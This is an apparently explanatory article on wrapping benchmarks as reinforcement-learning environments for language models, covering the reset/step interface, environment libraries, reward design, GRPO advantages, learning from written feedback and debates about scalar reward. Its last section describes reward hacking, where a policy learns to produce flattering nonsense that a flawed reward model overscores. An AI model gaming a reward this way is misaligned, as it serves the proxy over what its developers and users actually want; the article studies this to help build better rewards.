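# Turning Benchmarks into Reinforcement-Learning Environments for Language Models

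## Benchmarks, environments and the reset and step interface

Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of judging the answers, to measure how capable a language model is. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since a benchmark already produces scores, developers can often use one for training by wrapping its tasks in an environment, which is a program that the training algorithm can call. The environment presents a task, accepts the model's actions, and returns a result with a score.

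A benchmark that quizzes a model on capital cities consists of questions with known answers and two pieces of software, a harness and a scorer. The harness is the program that builds the prompt, runs any tools the model calls, and extracts the answer from the reply. The scorer is the code, or sometimes a second model, that grades the answer. The benchmark's result is usually the average score over all the questions, and running the benchmark does not change the model.

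Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the same situation. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that takes an action at each step and gets back an observation (what it can see of the environment) and a reward (a single number). An episode runs from the start of the interaction until the environment reaches an end state, and the goal is to maximize the expected total reward per episode. With a language model, the action is usually a whole reply and the observation is text, such as a question or a program's output. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

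The difficulty of a task can depend on what the observation includes. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), by the maintainers of the OpenEnv environment library, describes an environment for scheduling meetings built by the company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the tasks named each calendar by its identifier, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

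### One episode, call by call

Training code drives an environment with two calls. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` submits an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes these calls in the notation of a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. `reset` draws a starting state $s$ from a distribution $\mu$ and returns an observation drawn from $O(s)$. `step` takes an action $a$, draws the next state $s'$ from $T(s,a)$, and returns an observation from $O(s')$ together with the reward $r = R(s,a,s')$. The agent sees only the observations, which in a quiz leave out the correct answer stored in the state.

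Here is the capital-cities quiz as an environment, in pseudo-code. The helper `ask` turns a country into a question, and `clean` converts text to lowercase and removes full stops and any spaces at either end.

```
class CapitalQuiz:
    items = [("France", "Paris"), ("Kenya", "Nairobi"),
             ("Australia", "Canberra")]

    def reset(seed):
        order = shuffle(items, seed)
        i = 0
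        return ask(order[i].country)

    def step(reply):
        reward = 1 if clean(reply) == clean(order[i].capital) else 0
        i = i + 1
        done = (i == 3)
        observation = "Quiz over" if done else ask(order[i].country)
        return observation, reward, done
```

Suppose `reset(7)` shuffles the countries into the order Kenya, Australia, France. It returns the question about Kenya and no reward, because the model has not answered anything yet. The harness puts the question into a prompt, and the model replies "Nairobi". The call `step("Nairobi")` returns a reward of 1, the question about Australia, and `done` as false. The model then answers "Sydney", and the next step returns a reward of 0 and the question about France. The model replies "It's Paris." Cleaning turns this into "it's paris", which does not equal "paris", so the reward is 0. `done` is now true because France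 was the last country.

The episode's total is 1 out of 3, although the model named two of the capitals correctly. This flaw makes a benchmark score too low, and in training it also pushes the model towards bare one-word answers, because the scorer accepts those. A scorer that searched the reply for "paris" would fix this, but it would also pass a reply that listed every city in Europe.

The single `done` flag follows OpenAI Gym. Towers and colleagues split it into termination, when the task itself ends in success or failure, and truncation, when a time limit cuts the episode off. The difference matters to algorithms that estimate future reward, which is zero after termination but after truncation is whatever the agent could have gone on to earn. Their example is a car race with a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, an agent that would crash just afterwards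 loses no reward. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer.

The quiz takes three steps, but no answer affects a later question, so a developer could equally make each question its own episode, with one `reset` and one `step`. Each episode would then be a single-turn task, like those in most maths and general-knowledge benchmarks. In a multi-turn task, the model's actions change what it sees next. In the word game Wordle, for example, the model has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and after each guess it learns which letters are right or misplaced. Tools have the same effect. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that a maths question becomes multi-turn once the model can run Python code and read the output before answering.

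Reward in multi-turn tasks often comes late. A chess game produces its result on the last move, and a seller's best argument may come several turns before the sale. The training algorithm then has to determine which earlier actions contributed to the reward.

### From OpenAI Gym to OpenEnv

OpenAI Gym collected Atari games, board games and simulated robots behind one interface. Brockman and colleagues standardised the environment and left the agent to the user, so people with different algorithms could run the same tasks. They also gave every environment a version number, because old and new results can't be compared if the environment's behaviour changes. Gymnasium is its maintained successor.

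Language benchmarks did not fit this interface easily. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) observed in *LMRL Gym* that most of them lack both multi-turn interaction and rewards. They built eight language tasks with simulators: five text games, including chess and Wordle, and three dialogues in which a second language model plays the other party. In Guess My City, the trained model questions a simulated person to find out where they come from. On a scale where 50 is the average of the example conversations, a model that only imitated those conversations scored 30 and the best reinforcement-learning method scored 88. GPT-4, with a few examples in its prompt and no further training, scored 92.3. It did worse than the trained models on most of the other tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that it did well here because the simulator had learned from text by GPT-3.5, a related model, so a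 simulated partner may inflate the scores of models that resemble it.

Four current libraries continue the interface: GEM, Verifiers, NVIDIA's NeMo Gym and OpenEnv. GEM keeps Gym's calls almost unchanged. The company Prime Intellect develops Verifiers and runs the Environments Hub, a public registry where each environment is a versioned Python package. According to Prime Intellect, the Hub had more than 400 environments after two months of bounties. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* mentions entries such as the AIME-25 maths competition and the game 2048. Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv in October 2025 (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, 2025), and the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral home for open standards, has hosted it since October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). OpenEnv runs the environment as a server and adds a third call, `state`, to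 `reset` and `step`.

All four need tasks, a harness and a scorer, but they draw the lines in different places.

| Library | Tasks | Harness | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | A dataset, a game class, or a container with instructions and tests | Wrappers that add tools and choose how much history the model sees | Reward logic inside the task |
| Verifiers | A "taskset" that loads the tasks | A separate program, such as Codex or Claude Code | Reward functions belonging to each task |
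| NeMo Gym | Rows in a file, or task folders | An "agent server" | A verifier, usually in a "resources server" |
| OpenEnv | Defined by the environment's own code | Outside the environment, with the client | A "rubric" inside the environment |

The word "environment" therefore means different things in different projects. NVIDIA includes the dataset, harness, verifier and state, and excludes only the model. In the current version of Verifiers, Prime Intellect uses the word for the control flow between agents: how many work on a task, in what order, and how the results are judged. OpenEnv's definition is still changing. In its documentation, the environment computes the reward, but Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) says that reward definitions belong in specialised libraries and announces work on letting them plug in.

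Sources agree more on how environments relate to benchmarks. Prime Intellect calls training environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing", a dataset with a harness and scoring rules. According to NVIDIA's *key terminology*, they differ mainly in which tasks each uses and in the measures that keep test material out of training.

Adapters let one library use environments written for another. Verifiers' *GymEnv*, which is still experimental, accepts any environment with Gym's reset and step calls. The developer supplies one function that turns observations into text and another that turns replies into actions. By default, the adapter sums the step rewards. If the second function cannot parse a reply, the episode ends and that step earns no reward. The documentation's example is CartPole, where the player balances a pole by pushing a cart left (0) or right (1). Its parser looks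 for a 0 anywhere in the reply before it looks for a 1, so if a model wrote "1, because the angle is 0.02", the cart would be pushed left and the model would be trained on the wrong action without any error.

Other frameworks can also use OpenEnv environments. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments* includes a code-execution environment from OpenEnv, and one of Hugging Face's *Tutorials* wraps an OpenEnv environment as a task for the evaluation framework Inspect AI, which runs the task and returns a structured result.

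### Several checks, one number

Most tasks need more than one check. A program should compile, pass its tests and be readable, but `step` returns only one reward. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* describes three ways to combine checks in OpenEnv. (The library calls every scorer a rubric, though the word more often means a written list of criteria with points.) A gate turns any score below a threshold into zero. A fail-fast sequence runs checks in order and returns zero as soon as one scores zero, which avoids running slow checks on attempts that have already failed. A weighted sum weights each score by importance and adds the results.

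Hugging Face's example requires the code to compile and then gives tests a weight of 0.7 and style a weight of 0.3. The style check is crude: 1.0 normally, 0.6 if the code contains two blank lines in a row. Suppose a submission compiles, passes three of four tests and has the extra blank lines. Its reward is

$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.525 + 0.18 = 0.705.$$

A submission that does not compile gets 0. Without the gate it would fail every test and still collect 0.3 for tidy spacing.

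Gates can hide partial progress. A stricter version of the same scorer also requires at least half the tests to pass. A tidy program that passes one test in four then scores 0 instead of 0.475, the same as a program that passes none. This matters little in a benchmark that reports only finished work, but a model early in training may need a reward that reflects such progress.

### What a benchmark lacks for training

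When a benchmark is used for training, the most common shortage is of tasks. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 100 games from a suite of more than 360, all drawn as grids of text characters. The run made 100 updates to the model, each from 1,024 episodes in 32 groups of 32, for a total of about 102,000 episodes. If each group worked on one question from a thirty-question maths benchmark, every question would come up more than 100 times, with 32 attempts each time. A game can avoid this repetition by generating a new starting position for every group.

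Training also needs a held-out split, which is a set of tasks reserved for testing the model. OpenAI Gym had no hidden test set, and Brockman and colleagues relied on users to publish their methods so that others could judge whether an algorithm had overfitted. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested their model on new starting positions, where its mean return rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1. New positions rule out memorised levels, but the games were the same, so they also tested the model on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, slightly above the 62.3% of a model trained on maths problems with the same recipe. Changes on two further benchmarks, in competition maths and software repair, were inconclusive.

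An episode's start must be repeatable. Environments usually ensure this with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, like the 7 in `reset(7)`. Algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compare several attempts at the same task, and the comparison is fair only if every attempt begins from the same state. Verifiers stores each episode's seed next to its opening text, partly so that anyone can replay the start.

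Finally, an environment has to run many episodes at once without letting them interfere. If two attempts at the quiz above shared one copy of the program, each answer would advance the other's question counter. Hugging Face's *Concepts* explains that OpenEnv gives every session its own instance. GEM runs a batch of environments side by side and restarts each one automatically when its episode ends. Running environments in parallel is not always faster. In tests by Towers and colleagues on CartPole, which needs very little computation, starting a separate process for each copy took more time than it saved.

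Episodes also need a length limit. GlyphBench's standard games end after at most 512 turns, which limits the compute each episode uses. Their total reward always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to mix games in one run.

### The harness as part of the policy

It is natural to think of the model as the thing in training and of the harness as plumbing. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write the policy as $\pi_{\theta,\eta}(a_t \mid h_t)$: the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ and also on the harness $\eta$. Training looks for the parameters that maximise

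$$J_{\mathcal D}(\theta;\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right],$$

the expected total reward over episodes of length $T$, with tasks drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. Only $\theta$ changes. But every episode passes through $\eta$, so the parameters that come out are the best ones found for that harness, and the formula promises nothing about another.

GlyphBench's experiments with Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, show how much the harness affects a model's score even without training. A basic harness gave the model the instructions and the whole conversation at each turn. A richer one kept a compact memory of plans and landmarks and added guidance for the current floor. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off near 11% of the maximum reward with the basic harness, however long it reasoned, but kept improving with the richer one, reaching 15.8% at the highest reasoning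 setting. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did better with the basic harness. These are averages of only five episodes, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The way the harness displayed the game made a larger difference. At a fixed level of reasoning, Sol reached 11.4% with character grids, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions.

GEM provides better evidence of how tool use affects training. Liu and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 2024 AIME maths competition with and without a Python tool. Before training, the model scored 10.0% without the tool and 6.7% with it, a difference of one question in thirty. Reinforcement learning without the tool raised the score to 16.7%, while reinforcement learning with the tool raised it to 30.0%.

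## Why training needs a number

In GEM's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the maths scores by changing the model's parameters $\theta$ a little after each batch of attempts. The rule for choosing each change multiplies a direction by the reward, so `step` has to return a number, and an expert's written comments can't simply replace it.

### The policy gradient

The simplest case is a single-turn task, which Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, treat as reinforcement learning with one step. If the policy answers question $x$ with reply $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and that reply earns $R(x,y)$, the expected reward is

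$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. The reward for a given reply does not depend on $\theta$. Only the probabilities do, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

No computer can add up this sum over every possible reply. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over replies that the model itself produces:

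$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

To estimate the policy gradient, the algorithm samples some replies, finds the direction to change the model's weights that would make each reply more likely, multiplies that direction by the reply's reward, and averages the results. A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces it consists of), and training software already computes these.

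Suppose a model with one parameter, $\theta$, answers "Canberra" with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "Sydney" otherwise. "Canberra" earns 1 and "Sydney" earns 0, so the expected reward is $p$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. Sampling gives the same slope on average if each sampled answer contributes its reward times the slope of its log-probability. "Canberra" comes up with probability $p$ and contributes $1\times(1-p)$, and "Sydney" contributes 0, so the average is $p(1-p)$.

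The calculation never differentiates the scorer, so the scorer can be a set of unit tests, the result of a chess game or a person pressing a key, none of which has a usable derivative. But the algorithm multiplies each direction by the scorer's result and then averages the products, so the results have to be numbers, and the gaps between them matter. If a scorer returns "good", "fair" and "poor", someone must decide how much better "good" is than "fair".

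In the example, "Sydney" has a reward of zero, so it contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward fixes this. With $b=0.2$, "Canberra" counts for +0.8 and "Sydney" for −0.2, so the update makes the wrong answer less likely as well as the right one more likely. The average gradient stays the same, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi]=0$. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It also compares each reward with what the model usually earns. A reward of 10 is excellent if the model usually earns 0 or 1 but poor if it usually earns 100, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

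### GRPO and groups with identical scores

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. Critics are expensive to train. GRPO does without one by making several attempts at the same task and comparing each with the group's average. For rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

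Suppose a model makes $K=8$ attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. (Belomestny and colleagues divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ in the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The algorithm uses these advantages in place of the raw rewards and limits how far one batch can move the policy.

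Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. If a judge model gives two attempts 0.71 and the other six 0.70, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, although the difference may be noise. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the same scores produce advantages of only +0.0075 and −0.0025. Belomestny and colleagues say that its designers wanted to remove a bias in GRPO and to stop replies from growing artificially long during training.

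If all eight scores are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens whether all the attempts succeeded or all failed. It also happens when a judge model gives the whole group the same mark, or when every guess is so distant that a distance score gives them all the same value.

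*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training on 190 maths problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, leaving mainly the KL penalty, a term in many training objectives that holds the model close to its starting point.

### Sparse and dense rewards

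How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ attempts in a group get the same score with probability $p^N+(1-p)^N$, a formula that Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use in their analysis. The chance of a mixed group is whatever is left:

| Success rate | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 32 |
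|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 27.5% |

At a success rate of 1%, the model learns from only about one in 13 groups of eight attempts, so it makes about 100 attempts for each useful group. At 50%, it learns from nearly every group. Tasks that the model almost always solves waste as much computing as tasks it almost never solves, so a benchmark that suits training at the start may stop being useful as the model improves.

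Larger groups are mixed more often, but they allow fewer updates from the same number of attempts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this trade-off in the game Snake with 6,144 attempts per run, enough for 192 updates from groups of 32 or 12 updates from groups of 512. Small groups did better, provided the learning rate suited them. With groups of 32 on the easy version, raising the learning rate fivefold increased the final return from 0.587 to 0.900, but doubling it from there made training collapse.

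Other remedies change which tasks the model sees. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), the algorithm DAPO detects groups with identical scores and resamples them, while GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Chen and colleagues train the model to write its own questions, and reward it for a question only if some, but not all, of its attempted answers agree. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8% without any outside questions or answers. On linear equations it rose from 44% to 60%, but a control run that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 55.3%, so much of that gain may not come from better algebra.

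None of these selection methods helps if the model never succeeds. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt without a single correct attempt contributes no gradient under GRPO or several related algorithms, including the one it proposes. A reward that is zero except for rare successes is called sparse. A dense reward gives partial credit, so failed attempts can receive different scores. In their programming experiments, Chen and colleagues use the fraction of five unit tests that a program passes as the reward. Programs in a group that all fail overall can then still score 0, 0.2 and 0.6.

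*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives partial credit to agents that answer questions by searching for documents. The reward is the answer's F1 score, which measures its overlap with the correct answer, plus 0.25 times a measure of progress in retrieving evidence. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. However, a worse answer can outrank a better one when their F1 scores are closer. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 and no retrieval progress scores 0.60, while an answer with an F1 of 0.4 and full progress scores 0.65.

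The small weight also does not limit the bonus's effect when every answer in a group has the same F1 score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the F1 score, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 0.25, as it would any smaller weight. This is useful when every answer is wrong, but when every answer is right, it trains the model to prefer the attempts that retrieved more evidence.

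### Turning a judgment into a number

Policy-gradient methods multiply each update direction by a number, so a written judgment has to be converted into a number before they can train on it. Suppose a painter looks at eight watercolours by a model and writes that the third has a muddy sky. GRPO calculates each picture's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that picture's reward, which it can't do with written comments. Showing the picture to the model as an observation may help it paint the next one, but doesn't give the algorithm an advantage.

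The most direct conversion is a rating, such as 7 out of 10, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. GRPO partly corrects for this if the same person rates the whole group. Subtracting the mean cancels a generous rater's extra points, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a habit of using only the middle of the scale. Neither step helps if the rater's standards drift between the first picture and the eighth.

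A checklist divides the judgment into smaller questions. If the painter cares about a clean sky (3 points), a readable outline (2) and visible brushwork (1), a picture with a muddy sky that meets the other two criteria earns 3 out of 6. The points make the trade-offs explicit, and another person or a judge model can apply them. But the model being trained gets no credit for qualities missing from the list.

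Saying which of two pictures is better is often easier than rating either one. Four pictures make six pairs, and eight make 28. A picture's win share is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, so one of four pictures that wins two of its three comparisons has a win share of 2/3. Win shares can be used as rewards, but they depend on the opponents. The best of eight watercolours can earn 1 whether the eight are good or bad.

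The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, finds scores that could explain the comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}}.$$

If people prefer picture A to B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's score is $\ln 3\approx1.10$ higher than B's. If they prefer B to C just as often, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%, even if nobody has compared them. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, and it doesn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the mean.

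Developers rarely have comparisons for every new reply, so they train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model can then score any number of new replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the policy to raise this score, usually with a KL penalty.

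The formula can't represent every pattern of preference. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits, because the three score differences would all have to be positive, but they always add up to zero.

### Learning from written feedback

Converting a critique into a score discards most of the critique's information. Several methods instead use the text itself to improve the model, so models can also learn without a numerical reward.

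The oldest alternative is imitation, in which an expert supplies a good reply and training makes that reply more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies. It raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, relative to a fixed copy of the original model. As Belomestny and colleagues explain, this needs no separate reward model. Both methods minimise a numerical loss, as all gradient training does, but software computes that loss from the example or the pair, so no one has to score a reply.

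*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) improves a model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors. A language model then uses this record to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, one resulting prompt included an instruction to use the second search to look for what the first had missed, and advice on how to find it.

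GEPA also uses numbers. Its feedback function returns a score along with the text. GEPA keeps a new prompt only if it has a higher average score than the prompt it came from on the same few tasks. It then scores the prompts it kept on a validation set and picks which to revise next from those with the top score on at least one task. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

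Qwen3 8B averaged 45.23 across six benchmarks with the original prompts, 48.91 after GRPO and 54.85 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used fewer than 4,000 on average. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, GEPA reached 62.33 and GRPO 43.33. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, GRPO scored higher, 38 to 32, possibly because instructions help most when the model lacks a procedure it could follow, while competition maths depends more on skill that a prompt can't supply.

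Two further experiments show how much GEPA relies on its scores. In one, Agrawal and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing which prompt to revise. On four benchmarks, always revising the prompt with the highest average score gave a gain of 6.05 points, compared with 12.44 for their usual rule. In the other, they reversed the score, so that the same process of reading and rewriting looked for prompts that made the model do worse without contradicting the task. GEPA found one that mixed the instructions with trivia about honey and dolphins, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of GEPA's attempts went on validation, where their only purpose was to produce scores for choosing between prompts.

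Song and colleagues use written feedback to change the model's weights. The model makes a first attempt, receives a critique, and makes a second attempt with the critique in its context. Users won't normally supply a critique, so the aim is to improve the first attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns mostly improved the second attempt. Their method, self-distillation, instead trains the model to produce the revised answer from the original question alone.

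A reward still determines the weight of each revised answer, and the choice of baseline matters. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and the critiques help the model get all eight second attempts right. If the baseline is the average of the second attempts, every advantage is $1-1=0$, and the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average of the first attempts, so each one gets an advantage of $1-0.25=+0.75$.

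Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the words of the critique. This prediction training needs no score and works even when every attempt has failed. But a model can learn to predict criticism without learning to avoid it, and Song and colleagues use the prediction objective alongside the reward. Both methods did better than standard GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

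There is also useful information inside the reward model. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, observe that a reward model can give nearly equal scores to replies that differ clearly in its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes just before the score. Their method, GraphAE, measures how similar the hidden states of a group's replies are, and moves the scores of similar replies closer together:

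$$\tilde r=(I+\lambda L)^{-1}r.$$

Here $r$ holds the original scores, $I$ is the identity matrix, $L$ is a matrix built from the similarities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. With $\lambda=1$, two replies with identical hidden states and scores of 1 and 0 would end up with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. GRPO then computes advantages from the new scores as usual.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 36.26% to 42.85%. Moving all scores towards the group's average by the same proportion achieved only 36.40%. When Li and colleagues shuffled the hidden states among the replies, results were worse than with plain GRPO, so the benefit came from the information in the hidden states and not from smoothing itself. The policy update still uses one number per reply, but that number now reflects more of what the reward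 model computed.

### Can one number express a goal?

Policy gradients need a number, but one number may not capture what people want. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis it can, because goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a general method for maximising it would also cover the special cases.

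Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets 0.4 and one of the first two gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights ranks the third policy first. A scorer that returned the lower of the two values would rank it first, so the objection applies to weighted sums but not to all scalar rewards.

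Strict priorities are harder to express, such as putting safety first and letting speed decide only between equally safe policies. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent this kind of ordering in general. A gate doesn't guarantee it either, because training maximises average reward, and higher scores on some programs can make up for failures on others. Suppose a gate gives zero to every program that fails to compile. One policy always produces code that compiles and scores 0.70. Another produces code that compiles only 90% of the time but scores 0.80 when it does, for an average of 0.72. Training would prefer the second policy.

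Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping several rewards separate lets an agent adapt when priorities change, whereas an agent given only the total has no basis for doing so. They reject the claim about generality because one reward is a special case of several, so methods for several rewards also work for one. Their larger worry is that an advanced AI maximising a single number would be more likely to act unsafely or unethically.

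In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. They proved that, under each definition, some tasks have no such reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does.

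Suppose a text should use either British or American spelling throughout, and a scorer rewards each word separately. "Colour, grey" and "color, gray" are both consistent, so both must earn the highest possible total. The mixed versions, "colour, gray" and "color, grey", contain the same four spellings between them, so their totals add up to the same amount. Since neither can exceed the maximum, both must reach it. The scorer therefore can't penalise mixing, but one that scores the text as a whole can.

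Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must satisfy for a scalar reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them. Four conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
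- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives if both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet all four conditions, each history can be given a number so that a higher average always means a better option. That is enough for a scorer that reads a whole episode before giving its reward. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, which governs how a preference between two histories changes when the same step comes before both. The five conditions together are necessary and sufficient for such a reward to exist. A version of the proof is written in the language Lean 4, so a computer can check it.

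Strict priority for safety violates continuity. Any gamble with a chance of an unsafe result, however small, ranks below a safe but slow option, yet removing that chance entirely makes the gamble the better option. Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a policy must keep its average cost at or below 1. Policy A earns 5 at a cost of 0.5, and policy B earns 10 at a cost of 1.5, so A is preferable because B breaks the limit. If each policy is mixed half and half with doing nothing, both mixtures stay within the limit, and the preference reverses because the mixture with B earns 5 while the mixture with A earns 2.5.

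So the dispute is partly about whether such goals are legitimate. People can accept the reward hypothesis if they think a goal must meet the four conditions to be coherent. But anyone who considers "never exceed this limit" a legitimate goal has to reject the hypothesis or add a constraint outside the reward. Bowling and colleagues present their theorem as a statement of what the hypothesis requires, not as an argument for or against it.

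A suitable number may exist without anyone being able to write it down, which is the bigger problem for people who build environments. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Littman and others on the difficulty of assigning a number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. They also distinguish two uses of reward: it defines the task, and it guides the agent as it learns the task. The theorems concern only the first use. A score of 1 for a proof of a famous conjecture and 0 for anything else defines its task perfectly, but a weak model trained on it would get only groups of zeros.

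### Optimising a proxy

Most rewards are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the quality someone wants. A proxy can agree with that quality on nearly all the replies a model normally produces and still fail as a training reward, because training changes which replies the model produces.

Suppose a reward model scores most replies accurately but gives very high scores to a rare kind of flattering nonsense. In a benchmark, the nonsense may turn up once in 100,000 replies and barely change the average. In training, the first such reply gets a large advantage, and the policy gradient makes similar replies more likely, because it reinforces high-scoring replies whether or not the scores are right. More of them then appear in the next batch and get the same high scores.

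Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, and optimised policies against the proxies. They tracked how far each policy moved from its starting point using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At first the gold score rose roughly with the square root of this distance. Later it levelled off or fell, while the proxy's score could keep rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the same thing happens in best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks one. The cause is therefore selection by an imperfect score, not reinforcement learning itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which have no explicit reward model, show a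 similar decline when the trained model moves far from the original.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data behind the proxy but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, the true quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The data consist of $M$ comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true quality can't exceed

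$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can do no better than choose the best relevant reply among those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Beyond a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation does not improve true quality and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

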